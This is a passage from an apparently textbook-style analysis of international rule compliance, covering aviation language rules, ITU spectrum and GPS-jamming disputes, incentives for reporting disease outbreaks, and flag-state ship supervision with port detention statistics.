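Many states were not ready to meet ICAO's language requirement by the 2008 deadline. ICAO asked its members to pay particular attention to reporting, before the deadline, any differences between their practices and the requirement. In 2007, its Assembly had already agreed to a delay, urging members to keep admitting pilots who did not meet the requirement for up to three years, until March 2011, as long as the pilots' governments had published plans for meeting it.

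The delay took this form because, under another rule in the convention, a pilot whose licence falls short of a Standard may fly in another country only with that country's permission. Members could have refused permission to pilots from the late states, but their own passengers and airports would then have lost flights too. They chose to be patient, much as the nine compliers in the ten-state example would rather tolerate one free rider than stop taking the precaution themselves.

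The United States needed no such extension to adopt "line up and wait", which its controllers began using on a single day. The comparison is imperfect, because one country changed a phrase while more than a hundred had to train people in a language. Still, it suggests that the cost of compliance matters more than the subject of the rule, since both rules concern what pilots and controllers say to each other over the radio.

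### Sharing the radio spectrum

A radio receiver picks up every signal on its frequency. Suppose two countries each license a music station near their common border, and both stations broadcast on 100 megahertz. Listeners between the two masts hear noise or whichever signal is stronger. If one station doubles its power, it takes some listeners from the other. When the second station doubles its power too, both reach the same listeners as before and pay more for electricity. If one had moved to a different frequency, everyone could have heard both stations clearly. Once the two governments have divided the frequencies, neither gains by using the other's, because its own listeners would hear the interference too.

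Governments record their use of radio frequencies with ITU by notifying its Radiocommunication Bureau of an assignment, which is a government's permission for a particular station to use a particular frequency. The Bureau checks the assignment against an international table that reserves each band of frequencies for certain services, such as broadcasting or air navigation. For many satellites, the government must also consult other governments whose systems the new satellite might interfere with. The Bureau then enters the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register.

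An assignment that passes these checks has a right to international recognition, meaning that other governments must take it into account when they assign frequencies. A new station that breaks the rules and interferes with it must stop. A government can leave a station out of the register, but its neighbours then have no duty to plan around it, and it has a weak claim if one of them later starts transmitting on the same frequency. A station that departs from the international table has an even weaker claim, because it may operate only if it causes no harmful interference to stations that follow the rules, and it cannot claim protection from interference by them.

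States go to some trouble to obtain this recognition. A satellite's entry can lapse if the satellite is not in use by a deadline, and governments that expect to miss it can ask the Radio Regulations Board, a group of twelve elected specialists, for more time. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) list such requests from Japan, South Korea, Spain, Oman, Iran, Italy and the United Kingdom in March 2026. Italy's request was for military communications satellites. The Bureau was taking 14 months to process requests for satellite coordination, although the rules allow four. A government that saw no value in the register could launch its satellite and use the frequency without waiting.

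The same meeting dealt with interference between stations on the ground. France, Slovenia, Malta and Switzerland sent reports about Italian broadcasters. On the Board's instructions, the Bureau's director had written to the Italian foreign ministry asking it to eliminate the interference and shut down stations that operated without coordination. Most affected countries saw little progress, although France and Italy had agreed on a method for calculating which stations could operate side by side.

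Geography may explain why the problem persists. An Italian station whose listeners live near its mast loses little when a weaker foreign signal from across the sea reaches it, but its own signal can ruin reception for people on the opposite coast. When the harm runs mainly in one direction, interference is more like pollution, and the stronger side has less reason to stop. Italy told the Board what it was doing to satisfy the European Commission and avoid infringement proceedings. That pressure comes from EU law, and the incentive to share frequencies had not been enough without it.

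### Who gains from the rule, and who pays to change

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner had argued before Fearon that states fight over which common rules to adopt for communications. He thought other scholars had paid too much attention to whether states cooperate and too little to who gains from the arrangement they choose. In his account, power largely determines the arrangement, because powerful states can influence who takes part, what the rules are, and what other states would lose by refusing.

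Under the rule for satellites, the first to coordinate and record an assignment gained recognition, which benefited early users. Developing countries, most of which had no satellites, worried that the best positions in orbit would be gone by the time they could afford a satellite. But they had votes in ITU, and in the 1980s its conferences set aside orbital positions and frequencies in certain bands for every member. The dispute is less heated now, but it continues. The minutes of the March 2026 meeting mention eight submissions that Angola made for the Southern African Development Community, using a special procedure meant to improve access to those bands.

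*All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009) explains why states often cannot settle such disputes by compromise. Each state would like its existing national standard to become the international one, because its own firms would avoid the cost of adjusting and gain an advantage over foreign competitors. A blend of two designs may work badly for everyone. In one example, two states divide a prize, and half of the prize is worth a quarter of the whole. A coin toss for the whole prize is worth half of it on average, so both states would rather gamble than share. But the loser has a reason to back out, so the states need a way to bind themselves to the result.

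He also argues that switching becomes harder over time, as countries build institutions around their own rules. He recommends "preventive care", or coordinating new national rules before they become established. Once compatible rules are in place, they become harder to abandon, and the agreement becomes increasingly self-enforcing.

Urpelainen examined negotiations over chemical testing rules at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The members managed to accept each other's test data, but not each other's versions of the notifications that companies file about making and marketing chemicals. He attributes the difference to how incompatible the national institutions already were. The cases are similar enough for a useful comparison, but they all come from one field and a small group of countries with capable regulators.

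The spread of 5G phones has created a similar problem for aviation. Aircraft measure their height above the ground with radio altimeters, which operate close to frequencies that several countries have opened to 5G networks. Some older altimeters also pick up signals from outside their own band, which hardly mattered while the neighbouring frequencies had little traffic. IATA (2025) reports that 5G in Australia, Canada and the United States created a risk of interference near airports and led to expensive retrofits.

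Keeping phone signals from interfering with aircraft altimeters costs money, whether airlines replace their equipment or phone companies reduce their power near runways. IATA represents the airlines, so it stresses their costs, and a phone company might reply that the altimeters should have had better filters. Both sides want planes to measure their height correctly, but they disagree about who should pay, and national regulators for aviation and telecommunications may each favour their own industry.

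### Jamming satellite navigation

The states in all of these disputes want the shared system to work, but a government at war may have a reason to disrupt it. Signals from navigation satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), are weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming means drowning them out, which a fairly low-power transmitter can do. Spoofing means broadcasting false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. An army may use either against drones and missiles that navigate by satellite. But the interfering signals travel beyond the battlefield, and an airliner flying at 10,000 metres can be in the line of sight of a transmitter more than 300 kilometres away.

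According to IATA's 2026 report, reported jamming events rose by 67 percent and spoofing incidents by 193 percent between 2023 and 2025. IATA had earlier said that spoofing incidents rose by 500 percent between 2023 and 2024 (Nigerian NewsDirect, 2025). If IATA counted the same way each time, reported spoofing fell by about half in 2025, from six times the 2023 level to nearly three.

Airlines' reports depend on crews taking the time to file them, so the flight data that IATA also collects are a useful check. *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025), a report in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, gives IATA's estimate of 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Interference therefore seems to have become much more common since 2022, even if spoofing reports peaked in 2024. A senior IATA official told reporters that the incidents began in the Middle East, spread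 to eastern Europe with the war in Ukraine, and now also occur in India and Venezuela.

These disruptions have mostly caused inconvenience rather than disaster, because airliners carry other navigation equipment. IATA (2025) linked none of the 2024 accidents in the Middle East and North Africa to interference. In November 2026, around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had GPS disruption for about twenty minutes. All seven Amsterdam-bound aircraft that reported problems landed safely.

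It can be hard to establish who is responsible for GPS interference. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites an analysis that placed a possible jammer at sea north of the Dutch coast, where six Russian-flagged vessels were sailing, but nobody has shown that they caused the disruption. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports that a Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for interference over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker.

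ITU has stronger evidence about interference in the Baltic states. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* collects the Board's decisions since late 2024, when the Board told governments that jamming and spoofing directly violate the Radio Regulations. At its first meeting of 2025, the Board noted that measurements had traced the source to Russian territory. That March, the heads of ITU, ICAO and IMO expressed "grave concern" about interference with satellite navigation in a joint statement, which IALA's *ITU ICAO IMO Joint Statement* (2026) summarises. A few months later, the Board concluded that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its own infrastructure. Some of the affected governments had received no reply to their complaints, and others only an acknowledgement.

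The Board's language grew stronger, but Russia's behaviour did not improve much. In March 2026 the Board recorded that Russia had still not replied to Latvia, although Russia had met with Lithuania that month. The interference was also increasingly disrupting mobile phone networks in some areas. The Board strongly urged Russia to solve the problem immediately, but it cannot fine a state or take away its frequencies. ITU (2026) lists another report on satellite navigation for the Board's next meeting, in June and July.

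ITU's constitution gives armed forces some leeway. Article 45 forbids harmful interference by all stations "whatever their purpose", but Article 48 preserves members' freedom over military radio installations, which must follow the rules against interference only "as far as possible". In 2024 the Board told governments to read part of a recent resolution on satellite navigation in light of both articles. It later rejected the idea that a war between two countries could excuse them from their duties to others. This seems reasonable, since otherwise the rule would not apply to any transmitter that belonged to an army. But a government can still argue that following the rule was not possible because its defence came first.

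Israel, by contrast, agreed to limits after Jordan and Egypt complained about interference. Early in 2025, it said that it had found no source on its territory matching the complaints. ITU brought the three governments together that July, and Israel then promised to transmit only in response to imminent and verifiable threats to human life or critical infrastructure, for less than 15 minutes at a time. By the end of the year, the Board knew of no further complaints.

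Israel did not give up jamming, and the Board's finding predates the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which had begun by March 2026. But Israel had reasons to compromise that Russia may lack. It cooperates with Jordan and Egypt on security, and could reduce the jamming that affected their flights while keeping what it considered most necessary. Russia is on poor terms with the Baltic states, which support Ukraine, and its leaders may not mind disrupting Baltic airports. Jamming can also harm Russia, since a jammer that covers the whole band can block receivers for its own GLONASS satellites, but Russia apparently accepts this.

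The ten-state example assumed that no state gained from another's failure to communicate. Without that assumption, coordination keeps a state following a rule only while the state values the shared system more than disrupting it. A state can also make this choice separately for each part of the system. In the same month that the Board noted Latvia's unanswered complaints, Russia wrote to complain about harmful interference to its own satellite networks. The Board postponed the matter because it was not on the agenda, and in April ITU posted *Submission by the Administration of the Russian Federation regarding harmful interference* (2026) among the papers for the Board's next meeting.

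## Why countries delay reporting disease outbreaks

A disease outbreak can stay hidden for weeks, unlike Russia's jamming of satellite navigation near the Baltic, which airline crews notice within minutes. The first officials to learn of an outbreak usually work for the government that would lose most by announcing it. States have tried to deal with this problem since at least 1851, when the first international sanitary conference met to coordinate action on cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, a study of eight countries, describes the two principles that grew out of that effort: governments would give early notice of disease, and other governments would limit restrictions that harmed trade.

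Countries are expected to report outbreaks, and their neighbours to keep borders open in return, but both rules are costly to follow. A country that reports an outbreak can lose trade. A neighbour that keeps its border open takes a political risk at home, while much of the benefit goes to the country with the outbreak and to everyone who will depend on early reporting next time.

### What a report costs and what it brings

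The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a public health emergency of international concern. Officials must report an event that meets any two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The risk of a trade ban therefore counts towards the duty to report, though it also gives governments a reason not to. The 24 hours begin only once officials have assessed the event, so a slow provincial office can delay a report for weeks before the limit applies.

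A country that reports an outbreak can lose a lot of trade. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) cites an estimate that Mexico lost $2.3 billion in trade in the spring of 2009, after a new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared there. A report can also bring vaccines, medicines and specialists, but WHO has little of its own to give. According to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), a working paper on outbreak reporting, donors decide how WHO spends most of its money, so WHO mainly gives governments technical advice. Most material help has to come from other states.

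China's handling of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) shows how long a government could wait under the older rules. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* recounts that the health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November 2002, 87 days before that report. WHO had received a signal on 27 November from a system that scans news media. The government dismissed WHO's request for more information, and at that time WHO could not alert other countries without the government's consent. In late February an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong. The disease eventually reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people.

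### When reporting pays

Suppose a government has found an outbreak that nobody abroad knows about. Let L be its loss from other countries' restrictions, A the value of the assistance that a report would bring, q the chance that the outbreak becomes known anyway, and F the extra penalty for having concealed it. A government that reports has a net payoff of A − L. A government that conceals gets no assistance and loses L + F if the outbreak becomes known and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is q(L + F). Reporting is at least as good as concealing when A − L is at least −q(L + F), which means that A must be at least (1 − q)L − qF.

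If L is 100 and F is 20, a government that sees a 50 percent chance of exposure needs assistance worth 40 before it gains by reporting. At a 90 percent chance, the formula gives −8, so the government gains by reporting even without assistance. It breaks even with no assistance when the chance of exposure is five in six.

F is hard to estimate because the Regulations contain no fines, so it consists mostly of how others react. Ge suggests that when WHO publicises an outbreak that a government has hidden, other states may infer that the outbreak is especially severe and impose stronger restrictions.

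The formula assumes that a state caught hiding an outbreak gets no assistance, but other countries may help it anyway to stop the disease. With that help, a government whose concealed outbreak is discovered receives A − L − F, and reporting is the better choice only if A is at least L − qF/(1 − q). The table shows the assistance needed in each case.

| Chance of exposure | Only states that report get help | States caught hiding get help too |
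|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 93 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Helping a country that hid its outbreak makes medical sense. But if a hidden outbreak has a 50% chance of being discovered, offering that help doubles the assistance needed to persuade a government to report. Donors who want early warnings should therefore offer something a government can get only by reporting.

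The formula leaves out the harm that an unreported outbreak does at home. A government that fears this harm has another reason to call for help, which works like a larger A. The formula also leaves out the people abroad whom an early warning would protect, because the government does not bear their losses. Governments are most tempted to hide a small outbreak that might die out by itself, since it is unlikely to be discovered.

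### Vaccines in return for reports

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses two changes in meningitis policy to test whether such incentives matter. After meningitis broke out during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many travellers, and Saudi officials reportedly focused on people from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported cases therefore risked making the pilgrimage harder for its citizens.

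The second change had the opposite effect. After a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996, WHO formed an international group to supply subsidised vaccine. To get it, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold, so a country that hid its outbreak could not receive the vaccine.

Laxminarayan and colleagues checked which of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases each year from 1980 to 2002, and measured the year-to-year change in the share that did. They left out 1988 and 1996, when the policies were changing. They used reports of measles, which neither policy covered, as a control.

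Among 54 countries, the share reporting meningitis showed almost no trend before 1988. Between 1989 and 1995 it fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. At that pace, about 19 countries would have stopped reporting over the seven years. From 1997, when access to vaccines began to depend on reporting, the share rose by about 6 points a year.

Measles reporting did not change significantly in either period, but it fell slightly in the first, so the decline in meningitis reporting is smaller when measured relative to measles, at 3.4 points a year. This evidence is weak because a gap that large could appear up to one time in ten even if the Hajj rules had no effect. In the later period, meningitis reporting rose by 6.6 points a year relative to measles, and a rise that large would appear less than one time in a hundred without a real effect. The evidence that a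 reward increased reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the Hajj rules reduced it.

Twenty-one of the countries lie in Africa's "meningitis belt", where large outbreaks are common. Reporting fell much less there than in the other countries, which also had the sharpest rise after 1996. Laxminarayan and colleagues think that a country with a long record of epidemics could not credibly claim to have none, while a country with a handful of cases could. This fits the decision rule, since a few cases are easier to hide. The fall was also larger in countries with Muslim populations (5.4 points a year) than in those with almost no Muslims (2.4 points), as expected if the pilgrimage was the reason. But the second group had only six countries, too few to support much of a comparison.

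Other explanations are possible. When WHO set up the vaccine supply, it also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis, which itself improved reporting. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that this should have helped most inside the meningitis belt, where the rise was smaller. The number of reporting countries had also peaked in 1987, so some of the later decline might reflect the end of an unusual wave of outbreaks. The policies might also have changed the number of outbreaks as well as the number of reports. However, more vaccine should have meant fewer outbreaks to report after 1996, and reports went up. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that their observational study cannot prove causality.

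International stockpiles of yellow fever vaccine for Africa and Latin America also improved yellow fever reporting, and a vaccine for rinderpest, a cattle disease, led to better surveillance of herds.

### Why other countries close their borders

A government deciding whether to report an outbreak also has to guess how large L will be, which depends on people it does not control. On 26 April 2009 WHO declared H1N1 an international emergency and recommended against trade and travel restrictions, because they would not stop the virus from spreading. By Worsnop's count, 47 of WHO's 193 member states imposed restrictions anyway. Forty-two of them banned imports of pigs, pork or other animal products, encouraged by the early name "swine flu", although people did not catch the disease from pork. Singapore restricted visas for Mexicans. Argentina, China, Cuba, Peru and Vietnam cancelled flights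 or introduced extra screening of arrivals.

Every state except Liechtenstein was a party to the Regulations by then, so the usual doubt about compliance records, that only willing states sign up, hardly applies. Fear of retaliation does not explain who complied either. The United States had one of the highest case counts, so most of the states that imposed restrictions risked annoying the world's most powerful country.

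Worsnop argues that governments use border measures as political cover. If the disease arrives and people die, a minister who banned pork or stopped flights can say that he acted. This cover should help most when a government depends on voters and has a weak health system, since the public will doubt that it can cope. Worsnop classed a health system as strong if the state could diagnose influenza type A before the outbreak, which 86 states could do. Democracies with weak systems were more likely than other states to impose restrictions, and they did so sooner. Their speed suggests that they were protecting themselves before the public had time to demand action. A single laboratory test is a crude measure of a health system, but these results fit her argument.

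Governments often disregard WHO's advice because of this kind of political pressure. On 3 February 2020, Seif Al-Abri, the head of disease surveillance at Oman's health ministry, told a government committee that WHO did not recommend travel restrictions over COVID-19. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) reports that half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China. In a poll during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, around 70 percent of Americans wanted tighter border measures, although WHO had advised against a general ban on travel and trade.

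*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) argues that states delay reporting outbreaks because they expect other states to impose restrictions, and those states cannot credibly promise to hold back. Every government would prefer that restrictions were rare, because outbreaks would then be reported earlier. But when a disease is spreading next door, a government that closes its border gets credit for doing so, while the damage to future reporting falls on everyone. In the numerical example, if other states could credibly promise to halve their restrictions, the assistance needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from 40 to 15 when there is a 50% chance that a concealed outbreak would be exposed.

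Worsnop also found that declaring an emergency, WHO's highest alert, may itself provoke restrictions. Nearly a quarter of states imposed them in both 2009 and 2014. She suggests that a declaration draws attention to the danger without increasing the consequences of ignoring WHO's advice.

WHO's advice against border restrictions may sometimes be wrong. Ge cites research published after the first year of COVID-19 that found border restrictions can help contain a disease in its early stage. If so, some governments that ignore WHO are protecting their people as well as their reputations, and they would sacrifice more by holding back than the Regulations account for.

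### Publishing without a government's consent

The revised Regulations also raise q. They allow WHO to collect information from sources outside government, such as news reports, and to share it with other states without the affected country's consent when the size of the risk justifies it. Baker and Fidler wrote in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006) that access to such sources reduces a government's incentive to hide an outbreak. They were less sure that states would follow the rules against excessive restrictions, which states had routinely broken under the previous version.

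Ge built a model of how the new power might work. A country's leader and WHO both detect an outbreak. A group of powerful states, such as the United States, Britain, France and Germany, does not know how serious the outbreak is and must decide how much help to send and how strictly to close its borders. These states care more about a country that is closely integrated with them politically and economically, because its troubles disrupt their own affairs. In the model, α measures this integration from 0 to 1, and μ is the probability these states assign to the outbreak being serious. They send help worth μ(1 + α)/γ and impose restrictions of (μ − α)/λ, or none if that number is negative, where γ and λ measure how burdensome help and restrictions are to them.

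Suppose that γ is 2, λ is 1 and everyone is certain that the outbreak is serious. A well-connected country, with α at 0.8, gets 0.9 in help and 0.2 in restrictions, so it gains by reporting, whatever WHO does. An isolated country, with α at 0.2, gets 0.6 in help and 0.8 in restrictions, so it prefers silence as long as overruling it would be politically damaging for WHO. When the new Regulations made overruling less damaging, isolated countries had to expect their outbreaks to become public, which gave them more reason to announce them first.

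To test this, Ge collected 2,874 notices from WHO's Disease Outbreak News, a web page that lists outbreaks of international importance, and counted them by country and year for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured a country's isolation by how far its votes in the United Nations General Assembly were from those of the United States. After 2005, the number of notices rose more in countries that voted further from the United States. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference.

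The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the statistical method. In the simplest version, each extra point of voting distance goes with a rise in notices about 8 percent larger. When Ge allows every country its own curved trend over time, the figure is about 38 percent. Both figures are for the number of notices plus one, since three-quarters of the country-years had none. When Ge fixes each country's isolation at its average before the reform, one of the four versions shows no significant effect.

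WHO writes these notices, and after the reform it no longer needed official confirmation to publish them. Their number could therefore have risen even if no government behaved differently. The result held after Ge removed the notices that gave no sign of government cooperation. It also held after Ge controlled for outbreaks recorded in an independent medical database.

Ge dates the reform from 2005, when states approved it, although it did not take effect until 2007. The reason given is that WHO had already published information against a government's wishes during SARS, so governments could anticipate the change. That is plausible, but it means the study cannot easily separate the effect of the legal power from the effect of SARS itself.

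If Ge is right, the new power gets isolated countries to report by making them worse off. In the numerical example, a country that expects no help and faces a 50 percent chance of exposure loses 60 on average by hiding its outbreak. If the chance rises to 90 percent, it loses 108 by hiding and 100 by reporting, so it reports. It now loses 100 instead of 60, and most of the gain goes to countries that receive the warning. Assistance that depends on reporting, like the meningitis vaccine, can also get countries to report, while leaving them better off.

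### Staff, laboratories and permission

Threats and rewards cannot make a government report an outbreak it has not detected. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists, the specialists who investigate outbreaks on the ground, in 19 countries and territories. Half said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, more than for any other barrier. Nearly half said the same about a lack of laboratories to identify the germ, and just as many about a lack of resources to detect outbreaks. One respondent in a poor municipality ran disease surveillance, vaccination, rabies control and other programmes alone.

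Of the 56 epidemiologists, 44 said that fear of economic damage had at least some impact, nearly as many as the 46 who said this about the shortage of staff. The same official often faces both problems. Capacity looks like the larger problem when only "high impact" answers are counted. Twenty (36 percent) said that economic fear had a high impact, and 22 said the same of pressure on staff not to report.

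The pressure to delay often comes from local or provincial governments. One interviewee had investigated a cholera outbreak in a town that refused to declare it because the town depended on tourism. Another described a province that blocked a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, from reaching the central ministry. A province that reports an outbreak bears most of the cost, while the rest of the country gets most of the benefit. A country that reports to WHO is in a similar position. When a province withholds a report, the national government may miss its 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO because it doesn't know about the outbreak.

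Talwar and colleagues also report that some national governments notify WHO only after starting their own response. One interviewee described confirming an outbreak, responding to it, and writing to WHO a week or two later. Perhaps these governments want to say the outbreak is under control before anyone restricts travel. This finding rests on a few interviews, and the survey cannot show how common the practice is. Its 56 respondents volunteered from a group that probably numbers in the thousands, and only six of them worked in high-income countries. As epidemiologists, they may also know more about staff shortages than about ministers' reasons for delaying. When asked what would improve reporting, 40 named training and only 11 named punishment for failing to report, perhaps partly because they or their countries would be the ones punished.

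Worsnop's 2019 article *Concealing Disease* used data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test whether delays come from inability or unwillingness to report. It concludes that both delay reports, and that building surveillance capacity may not be enough to prevent delays. The cause of a delay is hard to tell from dates alone. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* notes that WHO generally verifies an outbreak only after a laboratory has confirmed it and the national authorities have agreed, so a late date could reflect poor laboratory access or official reluctance. States' self-assessed capacity scores do not identify the cause either, since a state with a high score may still report late.

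Incentives also affect a country's capacity to detect outbreaks over the long run. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that a country with little reason to report will not run surveillance effectively, and that officials are unlikely to look for an outbreak they can do little to contain, especially if finding it brings sanctions. Money for laboratories still helps, but officials may send few samples to a donor-funded laboratory if the donor does not also change the consequences of a positive test.

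### New rules and the 2026 Ebola epidemic

WHO's members have changed the law again since COVID-19. In 2024 they amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, called a pandemic emergency. In 2025 they adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement, partly to address an old complaint from poorer countries, which feared that they would supply virus samples and then be among the last to receive the vaccines made from them. Indonesia, for example, had demanded access to vaccines in 2008 in return for samples of avian influenza. Under the agreement, countries would share samples quickly and manufacturers would set aside part of their production for WHO to distribute, but governments still had to negotiate the detailed terms in an annex.

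This exchange would increase A in a pandemic. It would be a weaker incentive to report early than the meningitis vaccine, though, because WHO would distribute the products according to need, and a country that reported late could still be among the neediest.

The United States, long one of WHO's largest contributors, withdrew from the organisation in early 2026. HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026) notes that the withdrawal may limit American access to information about infectious diseases. Countries with outbreaks may also expect less help through WHO.

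An Ebola epidemic tested these arrangements within months. On 17 May WHO's director-general declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but judged that the epidemic did not meet the criteria for the new category of pandemic emergency. By then the Congo had 10 confirmed and 336 suspected cases, including 88 deaths, and WHO warned that the true number could be much larger. By the next day the United States had restricted entry, introduced extra screening and advised its citizens not to travel to the Congo, although its health agency called the risk to the American public extremely low.

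The Congo had little to gain from reporting cases. The epidemic came from the Bundibugyo virus, a less common cause of Ebola that had no approved vaccine or treatment, according to WHO's *Emergency Committee Recommendations Regarding the Epidemic of Ebola Virus* (2026). WHO asked both governments to report suspected, probable and confirmed cases every day. In return they could expect trained staff, protective equipment and trials of experimental drugs, but no ready supply of vaccine like the one that had encouraged meningitis reporting.

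Several hundred suspected cases at the time of the declaration do not prove that officials had concealed anything. According to the recommendations, GeneXpert, a rapid testing machine common in African laboratories, cannot detect the virus in this outbreak, so a patient could test negative and still have Ebola. Parts of the eastern Congo were also in a long humanitarian crisis, and WHO asked for security corridors so that health workers could reach people safely.

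Uganda had only two confirmed cases by 22 May and quickly brought its part of the epidemic under control. In late August, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised Uganda's government and recorded no new cases there since 16 July, but called the epidemic's growth in the Congo a grave concern. By 17 November, WHO (2026) put the total at more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, in eight Congolese provinces.

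An epidemic of that size cannot stay secret, so by May the Congolese government would have gained almost nothing from silence. A government is more tempted to stay silent some weeks earlier, when a remote district has reported a few unexplained deaths, there is no test result, and the cause might still turn out to be malaria.

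## Supervision of ships and aircraft, and the use of port and airspace access to enforce it

In shipping, as in disease reporting, the government responsible for preventing a disaster is often not the one that would suffer from it. A tanker owned by a Greek company may fly the flag of the Marshall Islands and sink off Spain. The Marshall Islands is mainly responsible for making sure the ship is seaworthy, but the oil would not reach its coast.

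### What a flag state must do

Article 94 of the *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982), which the Centre for International Law has published in an unofficial version, lists the duties of flag states. A flag state must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships. It must have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at appropriate intervals after that, and ensure that the officers and crew are suitably qualified. If an accident on the high seas kills another country's citizens or seriously damages the marine environment, the flag state must hold an inquiry.

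Article 94 gives other governments little power over a flag state that neglects these duties. A government with clear grounds to think that a ship lacks proper supervision may report the facts to the flag state. The flag state must then investigate, but it has to act only "if appropriate", and it makes that judgment itself.

More detailed rules come from SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (Overheid.nl, *Internationaal Verdrag voor de beveiliging van mensenlevens op zee, 1974*, 1974). It covers passenger ships and most cargo ships of at least 500 tons on international voyages. Passenger ships need a full survey every year. Cargo ships need one at least every five years, with smaller checks in between. A flag state may leave the surveys to private organisations, mostly the classification societies that also set technical standards for hulls and engines. It must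 still "fully guarantee" that the surveys are complete and efficient.

Ships that pass their surveys receive certificates, which the other parties to SOLAS must accept as their own. This saves every port from surveying every ship, but it also means that a certificate from a careless government initially carries as much weight as one from a careful government. Flag states must send IMO the relevant findings of their accident investigations, but SOLAS spares them some embarrassment by barring IMO from revealing a ship's name or nationality in reports based on those findings.

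### Fees, surveys and wrecks

Shipowners can choose which country's flag their ships fly, because many countries run open registries, which accept ships whose owners and crews have no other connection with the country. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but governments have never agreed on what counts as one. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the largest open registries, and ships under their flags accounted for about 35 percent of all inspections in European and Canadian ports in 2025.

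A registry earns fees from each ship, while careful supervision costs money and may drive owners away. Suppose a registry has 500 ships, charges each $20,000 a year and spends $5,000 per ship on supervision, leaving it $7.5 million. If it doubles its spending per ship and a tenth of the owners leave for a laxer registry, it is left with $4.5 million. The stricter policy might prevent $10 million a year in damage from wrecks, but the registry gains none of that if the wrecks would have happened on other countries' coasts.

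This is the same problem as the costly precaution in the ten-state example, but competition makes it worse. A state that skips the precaution still saves money, and it can also win customers from states that take it.

Owners have some reason to look after their ships. A new gas carrier is worth a great deal, and its insurers and customers will ask about its condition. But an old cargo ship close to scrapping has little value left to protect, and its owner may prefer to run it for another two years without replacing the fire pumps. Supervision matters most for these old ships, and their owners have the strongest reason to look for a flag state that does not supervise.

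### The rules for avoiding collisions

The same ships generally follow the international collision rules. When two ships under power meet head-on, each turns to starboard (right). A captain who turned left would steer into the other ship's path and could lose his own ship. A registry that let its captains choose a side would save no money and attract no customers. These rules therefore work much like the standard phrases in aviation.

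The law of the sea treats the two kinds of rule differently. Foreign ships passing through a country's coastal waters must obey the generally accepted collision rules. But the country may apply its own rules on the ships' design, construction, crew or equipment only if those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards.

Port inspections offer some evidence that ships follow the collision rules. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers inspections under an agreement between European and Canadian maritime authorities. In 2025 inspectors recorded 51,797 deficiencies, of which 488 (0.9 percent) fell under the collision rules and 8,713 under the SOLAS chapter on fire safety.

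This comparison is weaker than it looks. An inspector in port can check a ship's lights and sound signals but cannot see how it steered the week before. A ship also has many more fire doors than foghorns, so inspectors have more chances to find faults in the doors. Some parts of collision avoidance are expensive. The rules require a proper lookout at all times, which takes enough crew for the officers to rest. Inspectors recorded 733 deficiencies under the watchkeeping standards for seafarers, about 50% more than under the collision rules. An owner who saves money on crew bears some of the risk of a collision, but may not be on board to face the physical danger.

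### Detention rates by flag

Port inspectors may hold a ship that is too dangerous to sail until the owner repairs it. In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships in 688 of them. This detention rate of 4.2 percent was higher than in either of the previous two years, and well above the roughly 3 percent recorded just before the pandemic. The Paris MoU found no particular kind of fault that explained the increase.

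The rates vary widely between flags. The last column shows whether the Paris MoU puts the flag on its white list of good performers or its black list of poor ones. Flags in between go on a grey list.

| Flag | Inspections, 2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
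| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% | White |
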